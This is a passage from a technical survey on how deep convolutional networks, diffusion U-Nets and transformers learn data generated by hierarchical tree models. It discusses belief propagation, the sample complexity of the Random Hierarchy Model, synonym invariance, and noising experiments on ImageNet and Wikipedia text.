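The proof covers models in which a descendant becomes fully independent of its ancestor after a fixed number of steps, meaning that the second eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the table of transition probabilities is zero. In general, $\lambda$ replaces $\theta$ in the threshold. Koehler and Mossel asked whether low-degree polynomials fail whenever $s\lambda^2 < 1$. Huang and Mossel proved this for degrees of order $\log n$ in *Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (2024) and raised the degree to $n^c$ in *Optimal Low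 degree hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (2025). Their result covers every broadcast process in which any symbol can eventually lead to any other without a fixed cycle, and it does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

It also gives a depth bound for one type of network. If every unit applies a polynomial of degree at most $k$ to a weighted sum, a network with $r$ layers computes a polynomial of degree at most $k^r$. Reaching degree $n^c$ therefore requires the number of layers to grow in proportion to $L$. The argument does not extend to ReLU units, which are not polynomials, and Huang and Mossel call such bounds notoriously difficult to prove. The failure of low-degree polynomials also does not imply that other methods fail, although researchers often treat it as a sign that no fast algorithm exists. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) discusses broadcasting on trees as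 a case in which low-degree polynomials fail but belief propagation is fast.

### Fewer layers than levels

A network can have fewer layers than the tree has levels, because one layer can handle several levels at once. In the example with 20 children, the recursive rule turns 20 symbols into one, so applying it twice turns 400 symbols into one, and a network can store the result of both steps in a single large table. If each table covers a block of the tree with about $\log_2 n$ nodes at its base, it has roughly $v^{\log_2 n}$ rows, which is a power of $n$. A network made of such tables has polynomial size and a depth of order $L/\log L$. It recovers the root in the regime of Mossel's problem, so the answer to that problem, taken literally, is no. The theorems on circuits and polynomials leave open whether a fixed number of layers would be enough for these processes.

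The better argument for one layer per level is that it keeps the layers small. With 32 symbols and two children per node, 1,024 filters are enough for any one level, but a layer that handles two levels may need about a million, and one that handles three may need about a trillion.

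## Whether gradient training finds the computation

A network with one layer per level of the hierarchy can be small, but training still has to find its weights. Mei's bounds don't account for training, so they don't capture the cases in which learning fails on hierarchical data because correlations are missing.

### Easy to infer, hard to learn

The parents X and Y from the discussion of joint rules show how this can happen. X generates (1,1) or (2,2), and Y generates (1,2) or (2,1). Suppose every level uses these rules, with X written as 1 and Y as 2. The root is then 1 if the leaves contain an even number of 2s, and 2 otherwise. Anyone who knows the rules can find the label by working up the tree pair by pair. But someone who sees all the leaves except one knows nothing about the label, because the last leaf determines whether the number of 2s is even. This is the parity problem, and Cagnetta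 and colleagues note that gradient-based methods cannot learn it efficiently.

They also built versions of the Random Hierarchy Model with more symbols, in which every group of children is equally common in all classes, at every position and level. On these data, convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible strings. The failure was clearest with more than two symbols.

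Mei's assumptions exclude these joint rules, but they don't exclude the problem. Take three symbols and let every child follow this table:

| Parent | Child is 1 | Child is 2 | Child is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13/30 | 13/30 | 4/30 |
| 2 | 7/30 | 7/30 | 16/30 |
| 3 | 10/30 | 10/30 | 10/30 |

Applying the table twice gives one third everywhere, so a grandchild is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 whatever its grandparent is. Koehler and Mossel's hard trees rely on the same property, but this table has no zero probabilities. In a tree with three or more levels, the parent of a bottom group is at least a grandchild of the root, so the group on its own carries no information about the label. Mei's theorems still apply, with $K = 7.5$, so good weights exist, and a polynomial number of examples would be enough for the best-fitting network to come close to the Bayes classifier. But a learner that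 builds its first layer by checking which groups go with which labels would find no association between them.

### Synonyms have matching statistics

When the rules are random, such correlations almost always exist, but they are small. Cagnetta and colleagues closely studied a tree with eight leaves, two children per parent, eight symbols, eight synonyms per symbol and eight classes. All 64 pairs of symbols are legal in this setting, so all $8^8$ strings (about 16.8 million) are legal and equally likely.

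Each class reaches the first pair of leaves through three choices among eight rules, which makes 512 routes to 64 possible pairs. A pair gets eight routes on average, but the random rules distribute them unevenly, with a typical deviation of $\sqrt{8}$, or 35 per cent. Seeing only that pair therefore typically moves the probability of a given class from 0.125 to between 0.08 and 0.17.

Two synonyms, meaning pairs of leaves with the same parent, change the probability of each class by exactly the same amount, while pairs with different parents usually do not. A learner could therefore count how often each pair occurs with each class and treat pairs with matching counts as synonyms. Replacing every pair with a symbol for its set of synonyms turns eight leaves into four symbols, and repeating this twice more gives the label.

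The counts have to be accurate enough to tell the sets apart. Among $P$ examples, a given pair appears in first position together with a given class $P/512$ times on average, and a count of $N$ has a relative sampling error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. This error falls to 35 per cent, the size of the differences to be detected, when $P/512 = 8$, that is, at 4,096 examples. In general, the differences have relative size $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$ and the sampling error is $(P/n_c m v)^{-1/2}$. The two are equal at

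$$P = n_c\, m^L.$$

A gradient step can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analyse a two-layer network that sees a single group of leaves, with a separate input for every conceivable group. All first-layer weights start equal, and the output weights $a_{h,\alpha}$ of unit $h$ for class $\alpha$ are random and fixed. After one step, the response of unit $h$ to the group $\mu$ changes in proportion to

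$$\sum_\alpha a_{h,\alpha}\left[\frac{N(\mu,\alpha)}{P} - \frac{N(\mu)}{n_c P}\right],$$

where $N(\mu,\alpha)$ is the number of examples of class $\alpha$ that contain the group and $N(\mu)$ is the total over classes. The group enters only through its counts. As the examples accumulate, synonyms' counts converge to the same values, and so do the network's responses to them.

Equal rule probabilities matter for this last step. If one synonym were twice as common as another, all its counts would be twice as large, and so would the response to it. The class proportions would still match, so a learner that divided by the total count could still group the two as synonyms.

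### How many examples trained networks needed

The one-step calculation is a simplification. In the main experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues trained all the layers together on sets of distinct strings, using stochastic gradient descent, which uses only a few examples for each step. They made the networks wide enough to fit the training labels perfectly and kept widening them until test accuracy stopped improving. The convolutional networks had $L+1$ layers. Fully connected networks, which have no built-in patches, gave similar results if they had more than $L$ layers.

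Cagnetta and colleagues counted the task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The number of examples needed was close to $n_c m^L$ for a range of depths and numbers of synonyms, and it did not depend separately on the number of symbols. Since the number of leaves is $d = s^L$, this is $n_c$ times a power of $d$, and the power is 3 with eight synonyms and two children per node. The table compares the formula with the number of possible strings for eight symbols, eight synonyms, eight classes and two children per node.

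| Levels | Leaves | Examples by the formula $n_c m^L$ | Possible strings | Share of strings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 1 in 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 1 in 8.6 billion |

A network with three levels to learn can thus classify strings after training on about 0.02 per cent of them, which it could not do by memorisation alone.

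Two-layer fully connected networks did much worse. They needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings, even to meet a more lenient target, an error below 70 per cent of the error from guessing. But Cagnetta and colleagues report this only for trees with two levels and pairs of children, where the two formulas differ by a single factor of $m$. The exponential advantage of deep networks is an extrapolation from these trees to deeper ones.

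Ren and colleagues treat it as a conjecture and prove only the part about deep networks. They put the number of examples shallow networks need at roughly $m^{s^L}$, which equals the number of legal strings when children come in pairs and $n_c = m$. For larger groups the expression is too big to take literally. With groups of three, two levels, eight classes and eight synonyms, it gives 134 million examples, but there are only 32,768 legal strings, and a network could memorise them all.

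Depth was not sufficient by itself either. If a very wide network starts with large enough outputs, it can fit the training data while its inner weights hardly move, which is called lazy training. Deep networks trained this way again needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the tree. So a matching architecture does not remove the need for exponentially many examples unless training also changes what the layers represent.

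To find out what the successful networks had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured the effect on each layer. Let $f_k(x)$ be the output of layer $k$ for the string $x$, let $x'$ be the same string after random synonyms have replaced all groups at level $\ell$, counted from the leaves, and let $y$ be an unrelated string. The sensitivity is

$$S_{k,\ell} = \frac{\big\langle \|f_k(x)-f_k(x')\|^2 \big\rangle}{\big\langle \|f_k(x)-f_k(y)\|^2 \big\rangle},$$

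with averages over strings and swaps. A value of one means that swapping synonyms changes the layer as much as replacing the entire string, and zero means that the layer does not react.

In the eight-leaf setting, the second layer and all later ones stopped reacting to swaps of leaf pairs. The third layer and all later ones also stopped reacting to swaps one level higher, and the pattern continued up the hierarchy. In every setting, the second layer's sensitivity fell at around $n_c m^L$ examples, as did the test error. This is good evidence that the networks solved the task by grouping synonyms level by level, because nothing in the training objective required the intermediate layers to be insensitive to such swaps.

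All the levels became invariant at the same training-set size, and the counting argument may explain how this could happen even if the network has to learn the bottom level first. Groups nearer the root have stronger correlations with the label, so the network needs fewer examples to learn them. It can't find these groups until it has grouped the leaves correctly, but a training set large enough for that is also large enough for the higher groups.

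### A theorem for training one layer at a time

Ren and colleagues turn this argument into a proof for their convolutional network, whose patches match the tree but whose designer does not know the rules. The theorem adds two conditions to those of the Random Hierarchy Model:

- No legal group may be too rare in the first position of its level. Its probability must be at least $1/(\kappa m v)$ for some constant $\kappa$.
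- Groups with different parents must be distinguishable. At level $\ell$, counted from the root, their lists of label probabilities must be at least $c\,m^{-\ell/2}$ apart, where $c$ may shrink only slowly as the tree grows.

Training starts with the layer next to the leaves. The layer applies its fixed random Fourier features to the first group of leaves, and gradient descent adjusts one matrix so that the output predicts the label of the whole string. This is a least-squares problem with a penalty on large weights, so it has a single minimum and gradient descent cannot get stuck elsewhere. The matrix then stays fixed, and the next layer trains in the same way on new examples, using the first group of the first layer's outputs. This process repeats up to the root.

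Two leaves out of thousands barely help predict the label, but the best prediction from them can still show which groups are synonyms. The random features of different groups are almost at right angles, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each group. The solution for each group is proportional to the label frequencies observed with that group, so rescaling the output to sum to one gives an estimate of the label probabilities. Synonyms have the same probabilities, so the next layer receives one tight cluster of vectors for each latent symbol.

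The vectors within a cluster still differ a little, depending on which leaves produced them. A higher layer could in principle use these differences to fit the labels, and Ren and colleagues cite an earlier example in which layer-by-layer training fails because lower layers overfit in a way that later layers cannot correct. In the tree model, the leaves below a group are independent of the label once the group is known, which is the same independence that makes belief propagation exact. The differences therefore give a higher layer nothing to fit on average.

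This proof also keeps errors small. In Mei's proof, they can grow by a factor of $2s+1$ at each level. Here, a layer only has to identify each input's cluster, so small deviations largely disappear. The accuracy a layer needs from the one below depends only logarithmically on the accuracy it must deliver. A network can remove errors this way only because each latent symbol is certain. If the correct answer at a node were a probability of 0.7, rounding it to the nearest symbol would itself be an error.

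The resulting number of examples is

$$m^{(1+o(1))L},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as the tree grows. The width and the number of gradient steps are polynomial too. The layer at level $\ell$ needs a number of examples proportional to $m^\ell$, so with eight synonyms the bottom layer uses about seven eighths of the total.

For small trees the extra factors are enormous. The count for the bottom layer is a constant times

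$$\frac{\kappa\, v^2 m^2 s L}{c^2}\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{v m \kappa}{\delta}\right) m^L,$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. In the eight-leaf setting, with $\kappa = c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives over 500 million before the unstated constant, about thirty times the number of possible strings. The ordinary networks needed about 4,096 examples. As with Mei's bounds, only the growth is informative.

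Ren and colleagues verify the second condition for random rules, but only if the numbers of symbols and synonyms grow in proportion to $\log d$ and the number of levels grows no faster than $\log d/\log\log d$. They prove a separation of at least $(20m)^{-(\ell-1)/2}$. The factor of 20 is negligible in that regime because its total effect is smaller than any power of $d$, but it would matter for a tree that gets deeper while the number of synonyms stays at eight. The condition is still an assumption for such trees.

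The procedure also differs in most respects from ordinary training, which adjusts all layers together, uses the whole input, and does not use random filters. Because the procedure trains one layer at a time, the theorem does not address whether gradient descent on a deep network settles on poor weights. Cagnetta and colleagues found similar growth in experiments with ordinary training, but did not prove it.

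Cagnetta and colleagues cite an earlier method for learning hierarchical data of this kind, the iterative clustering algorithm in Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's *A provably correct algorithm for deep learning that actually works* (2018). Like the theorem, it replaces ordinary end-to-end training with clustering. Clustering may also need fewer examples. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that a method that compares whole lists of class frequencies can find the synonyms with $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples, or about 1,450 in the eight-leaf setting. They leave open whether end-to-end training can match that.

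### Labels for the hidden symbols

Correlation with the root matters so much because the learner receives a label only for the root. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) studies the case where the learner receives many more labels. An example may have any number of them, such as "curved line", "wheel" and "car", and the learner sees all of them during training. The simplest labels are signs of bounded-degree polynomials in the input, and each of the others is the sign of a bounded-degree polynomial in simpler labels.

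Daniely proves that gradient descent can learn every label in such a hierarchy with a polynomial number of examples. He uses a residual network, in which each layer adds its result to its input, and trains it one layer at a time, as Ren and colleagues do. The algorithm must be given the number of levels and a limit on how complicated the functions can be, but not which labels depend on which. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, build the tree's grouping into the network.

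The Random Hierarchy Model fits this description if one adds a label for every possible symbol at every node above the leaves. The eight-leaf tree then has 56 labels, of which seven are correct for any given string. Each label depends on one pair of symbols from the level below, so a polynomial of degree two is enough. The parity tree also fits, because its labels at each node are simple functions of the two children. It no longer matters that a single pair of leaves gives no information about the root.

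Gradient training can therefore learn the hierarchy when it is given the intermediate symbols. It fails on uncorrelated data because it has to discover those symbols from the root's label alone. Ren and colleagues solve this problem for trees with enough correlation.

Daniely argues that rich labels are realistic because people have labelled so much of the world, at so many levels of detail. He supports this with a model in which a teacher's brain is a circuit and each extra label is a majority vote over a random selection of the circuit's units. With enough of these labels, the circuit's output becomes learnable, however deep the circuit is. But he concedes that a training example usually comes with only one of its correct labels, and leaves that case to future work.

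### What accurate classification can show

On clean leaves from the Random Hierarchy Model, even perfect accuracy cannot distinguish belief propagation from a parser that simply looks up each group's only possible parent. Swapping synonyms doesn't separate them either. When the leaves are clean, the parser and belief propagation assign the same parent to all synonyms with complete certainty, so both predict the invariance that Cagnetta and colleagues found. With noisy leaves, the two predictions differ. Suppose there are three symbols and the rules are:

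| Parent | Groups it can generate |
|---|---|
| X | (1,1), (1,2), (3,3) |
| Y | (2,1), (2,2), (1,3) |
| Z | (3,1), (3,2), (2,3) |

Let the noise be such that each leaf has a belief of 0.8 in its true symbol and 0.1 in each of the other two. If the true pair is (1,1), the joint update gives X a belief of

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73.$$

If the true pair is the synonym (3,3), X gets only $0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66$. The pair (1,1) gives X a higher value because it resembles (1,2), which also belongs to X. The output of a layer that carried out belief propagation would therefore change slightly after the swap, and a completely invariant layer would discard evidence about how certain the parent is.

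Ren and colleagues' theorem shows that each trained layer outputs approximately the true probability of every label given the first group at its level. That true probability is the root's exact marginal when only the leaves below that group are visible, and it is usually far from zero or one. The intermediate layers are therefore calibrated for one pattern of hidden leaves. But the visible leaves are clean, and the layer learns the probabilities by regression on observed labels instead of combining uncertain messages from below. The theorem does not cover what the network does when the evidence within a group is uncertain.

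Its proof would not carry over directly to Mei's model, where such uncertainty is present at every node. In the Random Hierarchy Model, every level has only $v$ symbols, so a layer's outputs form at most $v$ clusters. In Mei's model, the outputs must represent beliefs, and the number of different beliefs grows quickly with height. With two symbols, three children per node and the 80 per cent copying rule of the nine-leaf tree, a node one level above the leaves can have four different beliefs. At the next three levels, the number is 16, then up to 704, then up to 58 million. A layer that treated each combination of beliefs as a separate pattern would need far too many examples. A network could still succeed by exploiting the fact that similar inputs require similar outputs, as Mei's constructed weights do, but neither theorem shows that training would find such a solution.

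Hiding leaves in Cagnetta and colleagues' eight-leaf setting would provide a simple test for belief propagation. If one leaf is hidden, eight complete strings are possible and equally likely, so the exact probability of a label is the fraction of those strings that have it. One could train a network on strings with hidden leaves and compare its outputs with these fractions. A large mismatch would rule out belief propagation, but a close match would not prove it, since a network that could parse complete strings might check all eight. Enumeration becomes harder as more leaves are hidden, with 4,096 possible strings for four hidden leaves, so a close match in these cases would be stronger evidence.

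Cagnetta and colleagues trained their networks until they fitted every training label perfectly. This is reasonable when the labels are certain, but hiding a leaf can make them uncertain. With the same leaf hidden in every string, there are about 2.1 million possible inputs, so almost every input in a training set of 4,096 examples would appear only once, with one label. To fit the training set perfectly, a network would have to give that label a probability of one, even where the correct probability is three eighths. Networks trained this way could rank the labels well and still be badly overconfident.

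Garnier-Brun and colleagues compare trained transformers with exact marginals. A brief literature search found no similar study of convolutional networks, although one may exist.

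## Natural images and trees of varying shape

All the theorems and experiments so far concern data generated from a tree of known, regular shape. Photographs have no known tree, but tree models predict how data should change as noise increases, and researchers can test that prediction on photographs.

### Adding noise and then removing it

Sclocchi and colleagues add noise to a sample up to some time $t$, then run a diffusion model backwards from that point to get a new clean sample. A little noise changes only details, while the maximum amount produces a sample unrelated to the original. They wanted to know what remains of the original at intermediate amounts of noise.

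For the Random Hierarchy Model, they used exact belief propagation with known rules in place of a trained denoiser. Suppose that the reading at each leaf gives the true symbol a probability $p$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other symbols. The belief in the true group of children is then $q = p^s$. Let $r = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ be the share of the other legal groups that have the same parent. Averaged over the random choice of rules, the upward pass gives the parent's true symbol a probability of about

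$$p' = \frac{q + r f (1-q)}{q + f (1-q)}.$$

Only a fraction $f$ of the wrong groups is legal, and belief propagation corrects errors by discarding belief in the others. When $p$ is close to one, each level multiplies the remaining error $1-p$ by about $sf$.

If $sf$ is below one, there is a threshold. With 32 symbols, eight synonyms and pairs of children, $sf$ is 0.5 and the threshold is $p \approx 0.29$. The table shows the results of applying the formula repeatedly, starting from values of $p$ on either side of the threshold.

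| Leaves | 2 levels up | 4 levels up | 6 levels up | 8 levels up | 10 levels up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the first row the root is nearly certain, and in the second it is no better than a random guess. As noise increases, the class therefore changes abruptly, while symbols near the leaves change gradually. The change in class is sharper in deeper trees. If $sf$ is above one, even small errors grow from level to level, so any noise, however small, makes the class unrecoverable in a very deep tree.

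The order of certainty across levels also reverses at the critical noise level. Just below it, the root is more certain than the leaves. Just above it, the root can no longer be recovered, but each leaf's own reading still gives the original symbol a probability of 0.25. The new sample can thus belong to a different class and still contain small parts of the old one. Sclocchi and colleagues disagree with the researchers who introduced this type of experiment in 2020, who had concluded that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

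### The same experiment on photographs

Sclocchi and colleagues tested the prediction on images using a diffusion model with a U-Net, trained on ImageNet photographs without their class labels. Some of the generated images matched the prediction. After enough noise, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights.

To measure the effect, they used the layers of a separate convolutional classifier, ConvNeXt, as a substitute for the levels of the tree, since early layers of such networks respond to local details and late ones to whole objects. For 10,000 photographs, they compared each layer's output before and after the experiment using cosine similarity, which is one when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity of the final outputs fell sharply at about half the maximum diffusion time, while that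 of the early layers declined smoothly. The early layers became the most similar around this drop and remained so at longer diffusion times. Three versions of another classifier, ResNet, gave the same pattern.

A classifier's layers measure a hierarchy only indirectly, so Sclocchi and colleagues checked them by repeating the measurement on the Random Hierarchy Model, whose levels are known. They generated new strings by belief propagation and fed them to their seven-layer convolutional classifier, and its curves crossed in the same way.

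The crossing of the curves is better evidence that photographs behave like hierarchical data than the sudden change of class, which can also occur without a hierarchy. Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on data from two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions, using a fully connected classifier. The class again changed at a characteristic time, but the activations in all the layers changed with it and the curves did not cross.

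The curves depend on which clean images are plausible given a noisy one, so any denoiser that samples accurately from those images would produce the same curves, whatever its architecture. On the tree, belief propagation was just a way of computing the correct distribution. The curves are therefore not evidence that the U-Net passes messages.

### Parts that change together

*The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Alessandro Favero's doctoral thesis, contains follow-up experiments that look at which parts of a sample change together. Let $C_{ij}$ be the covariance, over repeated runs, between a change at position $i$ and a change at position $j$. The susceptibility,

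$$\chi = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}},$$

then measures roughly how large the blocks are that change together. On a Random Hierarchy Model with nine levels, it peaked where the class changed, at $p \approx 0.28$, close to the calculated threshold of 0.29. Near that point, symbols high up in the tree begin to change, and each such change alters a whole branch. When Favero masked leaves instead of adding noise, the peak came with about 30 per cent of the leaves masked.

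Favero found similar peaks in real data. In 300 Wikipedia passages, each 128 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), light masking changed isolated words. Heavier masking changed clusters of neighbouring words, and beyond a certain point the clusters shrank again. For images, he divided each of 344 ImageNet photographs into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and described each patch with CLIP, a separately trained image encoder. The peak came at 60 to 70 per cent of the maximum diffusion time, where the image's class also changed. The language model in the text experiment was a transformer, which lacks the layout of a U-Net, so the peaks probably reflect the data and not the architecture.

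Correlations between neighbouring positions do not produce such a peak by themselves. Favero shows this with a Gaussian random field, which has correlations that decay with distance as a power law but no latent symbols. The field's blocks keep growing until the noise reaches its maximum. This is also a problem for the frequency account of diffusion, because noise removes fine detail first in the random field too, without producing a peak.

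A peak could still arise without a deep tree, in a flat model with many classes where the leaves are independent given the class. Near the critical noise level, some runs change the class and others don't, so changes at all the leaves are correlated. With more noise, almost every run changes the class, and the correlation falls again. Unlike in a tree, the correlation in this flat model doesn't depend on the distance between leaves. The text experiment is therefore evidence against the flat model, because its correlations decline with distance. The image experiment is weaker evidence, since its grid is only seven patches wide and CLIP's description of one patch can contain information about the rest of the picture.

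### Where images depart from a regular tree

Even if images are hierarchical, they differ from Mei's model in several ways. The network is also a mismatch, because its filters usually overlap. Suitable weights still exist, as the nine-leaf example showed, but a network that simply added the outputs of overlapping patches would count the evidence from their shared leaves twice.

Objects in photographs also shift and deform. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) models this with the sparse Random Hierarchy Model, which places blank symbols between the informative ones. If 0 is a blank, the pair (a,b) might fill a patch of four as a0b0, a00b, 0ab0 or 0a0b. The label is the same in each case, so a classifier has to become insensitive to small shifts. Tomasini and Wyart found that networks acquired this insensitivity just when they learned the hierarchy.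 Mei cites the work as evidence that convolutional networks can learn such data from a polynomial number of examples.

These shifts change exact inference little. Each pair's four arrangements are four groups that the same parent can generate, so eight synonymous pairs become 32 groups, and the joint update of belief propagation still applies. But these shifts stay within a patch of fixed size. An object in a photograph can also move across the boundary between two patches, and then the tree no longer matches the image's structure.

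Fixed boundaries also make the correlation between neighbouring leaves depend on their position in the tree. Take a tree with two symbols, three levels and pairs of children, in which each child copies its parent with probability 0.8. Two siblings have a correlation of 0.36, but the fourth and fifth leaves, which are also neighbours, have a correlation of only 0.05 because their only common ancestor is the root. Photographs have no such drop in correlation at the middle. Linking neighbouring leaves directly could remove it, but the links would create loops, and belief propagation might then no longer be exact. Sclocchi and colleagues note that earlier work described images by wavelet coefficients at several scales and found that the resulting graph was not a tree. They suggest that this may be due to the choice of wavelets as the latent variables, so other latent variables might still form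 a tree.

Continuous pixel values are less of an obstacle if the latent variables remain discrete. Mei's denoiser already converts each real-valued reading into $v$ log-beliefs. If a bottom-level symbol generated a patch of continuous pixels, the network would only have to replace this conversion with the log-probability density of the patch under each symbol. Continuous latent variables, such as the angle of a head or the brightness of a scene, are harder to handle because a message has to describe a function instead of $v$ numbers, except in special cases such as Gaussian variables, where a mean and a variance are enough.

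### When the shape of the tree varies

In language, the tree also changes from one sentence to the next. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) introduced the varying-tree Random Hierarchy Model to study this. Every symbol has $m_2$ rules that generate pairs and $m_3$ rules that generate triples. A node generates a pair with probability $p_2$ and a triple otherwise, and its rules of that kind are equally likely. As in the original model, no pair or triple has two possible parents. All leaves are still $L$ levels below the root, but a string can have any length from $2^L$ to $3^L$. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) counts 1,872 different tree shapes for three levels.

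Parley and colleagues give the example of the string "efdef", generated by a tree with two levels. The root must have two children, because three would produce at least six leaves. The leaves can therefore be grouped as (ef)(def) or as (efd)(ef). The example's grammar allows both groupings, and they lead to different labels. Since both trees use the same number of pair rules and triple rules, they are equally probable, and the Bayes classifier gives each label a probability of one half.

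A network with fixed patches of two would split efdef into (ef)(de)(f). The "d" and "e" in the second patch have different parents in one of the trees and are part of a triple in the other. Patches of three would give (efd)(ef), which matches one tree but not the other. In a longer string, replacing a pair with a triple near the beginning shifts every later boundary by one position. A network built for a regular tree would then try to infer a shared parent for leaves that are not siblings.

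Exact inference has to consider all the possible boundaries. Let $M_{i,\lambda}(z)$ be the probability that symbol $z$, at a given level, generates exactly the $\lambda$ leaves that start at position $i$, and let $M'$ be the same quantity one level closer to the leaves. The upward half of the inside-outside algorithm computes

$$M_{i,\lambda}(z) = \sum_{k}\sum_{a,b} \psi(z;a,b)\, M'_{i,k}(a)\, M'_{i+k,\lambda-k}(b) \;+\; \text{a similar sum over triples}.$$

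The sum over $k$ covers every place where the first child's leaves could end. On a regular tree only one value of $k$ contributes, so the formula reduces to the joint update.

Uncertainty about boundaries matters more when symbols can generate a larger fraction $f$ of the possible pairs and triples. If $f$ is small, wrong groupings soon lead to a pair or triple that no symbol can generate, so the complete string usually has one possible label. Many strings are compatible with several labels when $f$ is large.

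### How the tested networks fared

Parley and colleagues trained convolutional networks with overlapping filters, each covering four positions and moving two positions at a time. At the bottom layer, every pair and triple of neighbouring leaves therefore fits inside at least one patch. With patches of three, every other triple would be split between two patches.

They also worked out how many examples a learner should need. Their proposed algorithm groups synonyms by their correlations with the label, as on the regular tree, but does so for both pairs and triples. A triple may correlate with the label only because it contains an informative pair, so the algorithm first subtracts the contribution of its pairs. They prove that it finds the correct rules when the correlations are exact and the number of symbols is very large. The resulting number of examples, up to a constant, is

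$$\left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1} v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}.$$

The formula gives 32,768 for eight symbols, two pair rules and 16 triple rules per symbol, three levels and $p_2 = 1/2$. Parley and colleagues conjecture that it also applies to deep networks trained in the ordinary way.

The experiments agreed with the conjecture. When Parley and colleagues divided the size of the training set by the formula's value, the learning curves for different numbers of symbols coincided. They did so both when ambiguity was low and in a setting with three levels and $f = 1/4$, where the formula grows as the fifth power of the number of symbols.

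The results for $f = 0.6$ and $f = 0.8$ matter more for the comparison with exact inference, because at these values many strings have several possible labels. With enough examples, the networks' test loss converged to the lowest value that any classifier could reach. The loss was cross-entropy, whose excess over this minimum equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's label probabilities from the true ones. To reach the minimum, a network must therefore get the probabilities right as well as the ranking of the labels. If the excess were 0.01, for instance, the network's probability for a label would be wrong by at most 0.07 on average.

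This partly makes up for the lack of direct comparisons between trained convolutional networks and exact marginals, but the evidence is limited to two-level trees, which have at most nine leaves. The uncertainty came only from the shape of the tree, as no leaves were noisy or hidden.

The match in outputs doesn't show how the networks handle moving boundaries. Parley and colleagues argue that a network must reconstruct the tree to learn from so few examples, but they don't base this on the contents of its layers. They say it is less clear how a convolutional network keeps track of which groups are next to each other once the groups differ in length.

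For comparison, they trained a transformer and a convolutional network with separate filters for pairs and triples, whose layers mirror the table $M$. The required number of examples grew at about the same rate for both of these and the ordinary convolutional network. With three levels, however, the specialised network needed far fewer than the transformer, and the ordinary convolutional network was in between. Building the possible group sizes into a network therefore reduces the data it needs, but a network can learn without them being built in.

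All leaves in this model are at the same depth. In real sentences, a rule can apply again inside its own result, as when a noun phrase contains another noun phrase. Parley and colleagues leave such recursion to future work.

### Looking for the role of each layer

If Mei's account is right, each encoder layer of a trained U-Net should contain log-beliefs about one level of the tree, and the matching decoder layer should add the evidence from the rest of the image. He suggests checking this in the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

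The closest test so far uses synthetic data. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) describes a U-Net trained to denoise strings from the Random Hierarchy Model. As the training set grew, deeper encoder layers became less sensitive to synonym swaps at higher levels of the tree. The decoder layers regained this sensitivity step by step towards the output. The order of the layers matches the order of the levels, as Mei's account requires. But as with classifiers, insensitivity to synonyms doesn't show that the layers contain probabilities. The decoder also has to regain some sensitivity in any case, because the output must specify the individual leaves.

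A brief literature search found no test of Mei's proposal on a U-Net trained on photographs. *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* (2024) examines a related question in SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. In one example, the vectors at a spot in a picture of a horse resemble those of the nearby background more than those of distant pixels on the horse's neck. This would be surprising if the layer represented whole body parts, but not if it represented small local features, so the example neither supports nor contradicts Mei's proposal.

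*Dynamic Importance in Diffusion U-Net for Enhanced Image Synthesis* (2025) mentions an earlier hypothesis about the role of each layer but takes what it calls an orthogonal approach, tracking how the importance of the transformer blocks in a diffusion U-Net changes during denoising. These blocks are another difference from Mei's network, because they let distant parts of an image exchange information without passing it up and down the hierarchy.

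Any test on photographs also needs a substitute for the latent symbols. Sclocchi and colleagues propose extracting them with hierarchical segmentation, which divides an image into objects and their parts. One could then add noise to the image and check whether an encoder layer predicts the parts with calibrated probabilities, using only evidence from the region the layer covers.

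## Why a transformer's layout does not show the tree, and how it can still do the inference

The patches of a matching convolutional network show which leaves are siblings. A transformer lets all positions interact in every layer, so its connections fit any of the 638,512,875 ways of arranging sixteen leaves in a full binary tree equally well.

Only the position codes distinguish one arrangement from another. Without them, the output at a masked leaf would depend on how often each symbol occurs among the visible leaves, but not on where it occurs. Counts alone can give the wrong answer, as in the nine-leaf example. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used the standard codes, which are sines and cosines of the position at several frequencies. These codes identify each position but do not mark which leaves are siblings, so the transformer has to learn the grouping during training.

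A layer also need not correspond to a level of the tree. Each layer adds its result to its input, so it can leave the input almost unchanged. A layer's feedforward network (the small network that processes each position separately) might also perform the computation for several levels. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers to classify strings from a four-level tree, three layers did about as well as four, although a single layer needed far more data.

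A convolutional filter reads the same patch of every string, but a transformer computes new attention weights for each string, so its learned parameters alone do not show which leaves interact. To look for a hierarchy, one has to run the network on many strings and examine the attention weights, or test what the vectors at each position contain.

### Belief propagation with one layer per level

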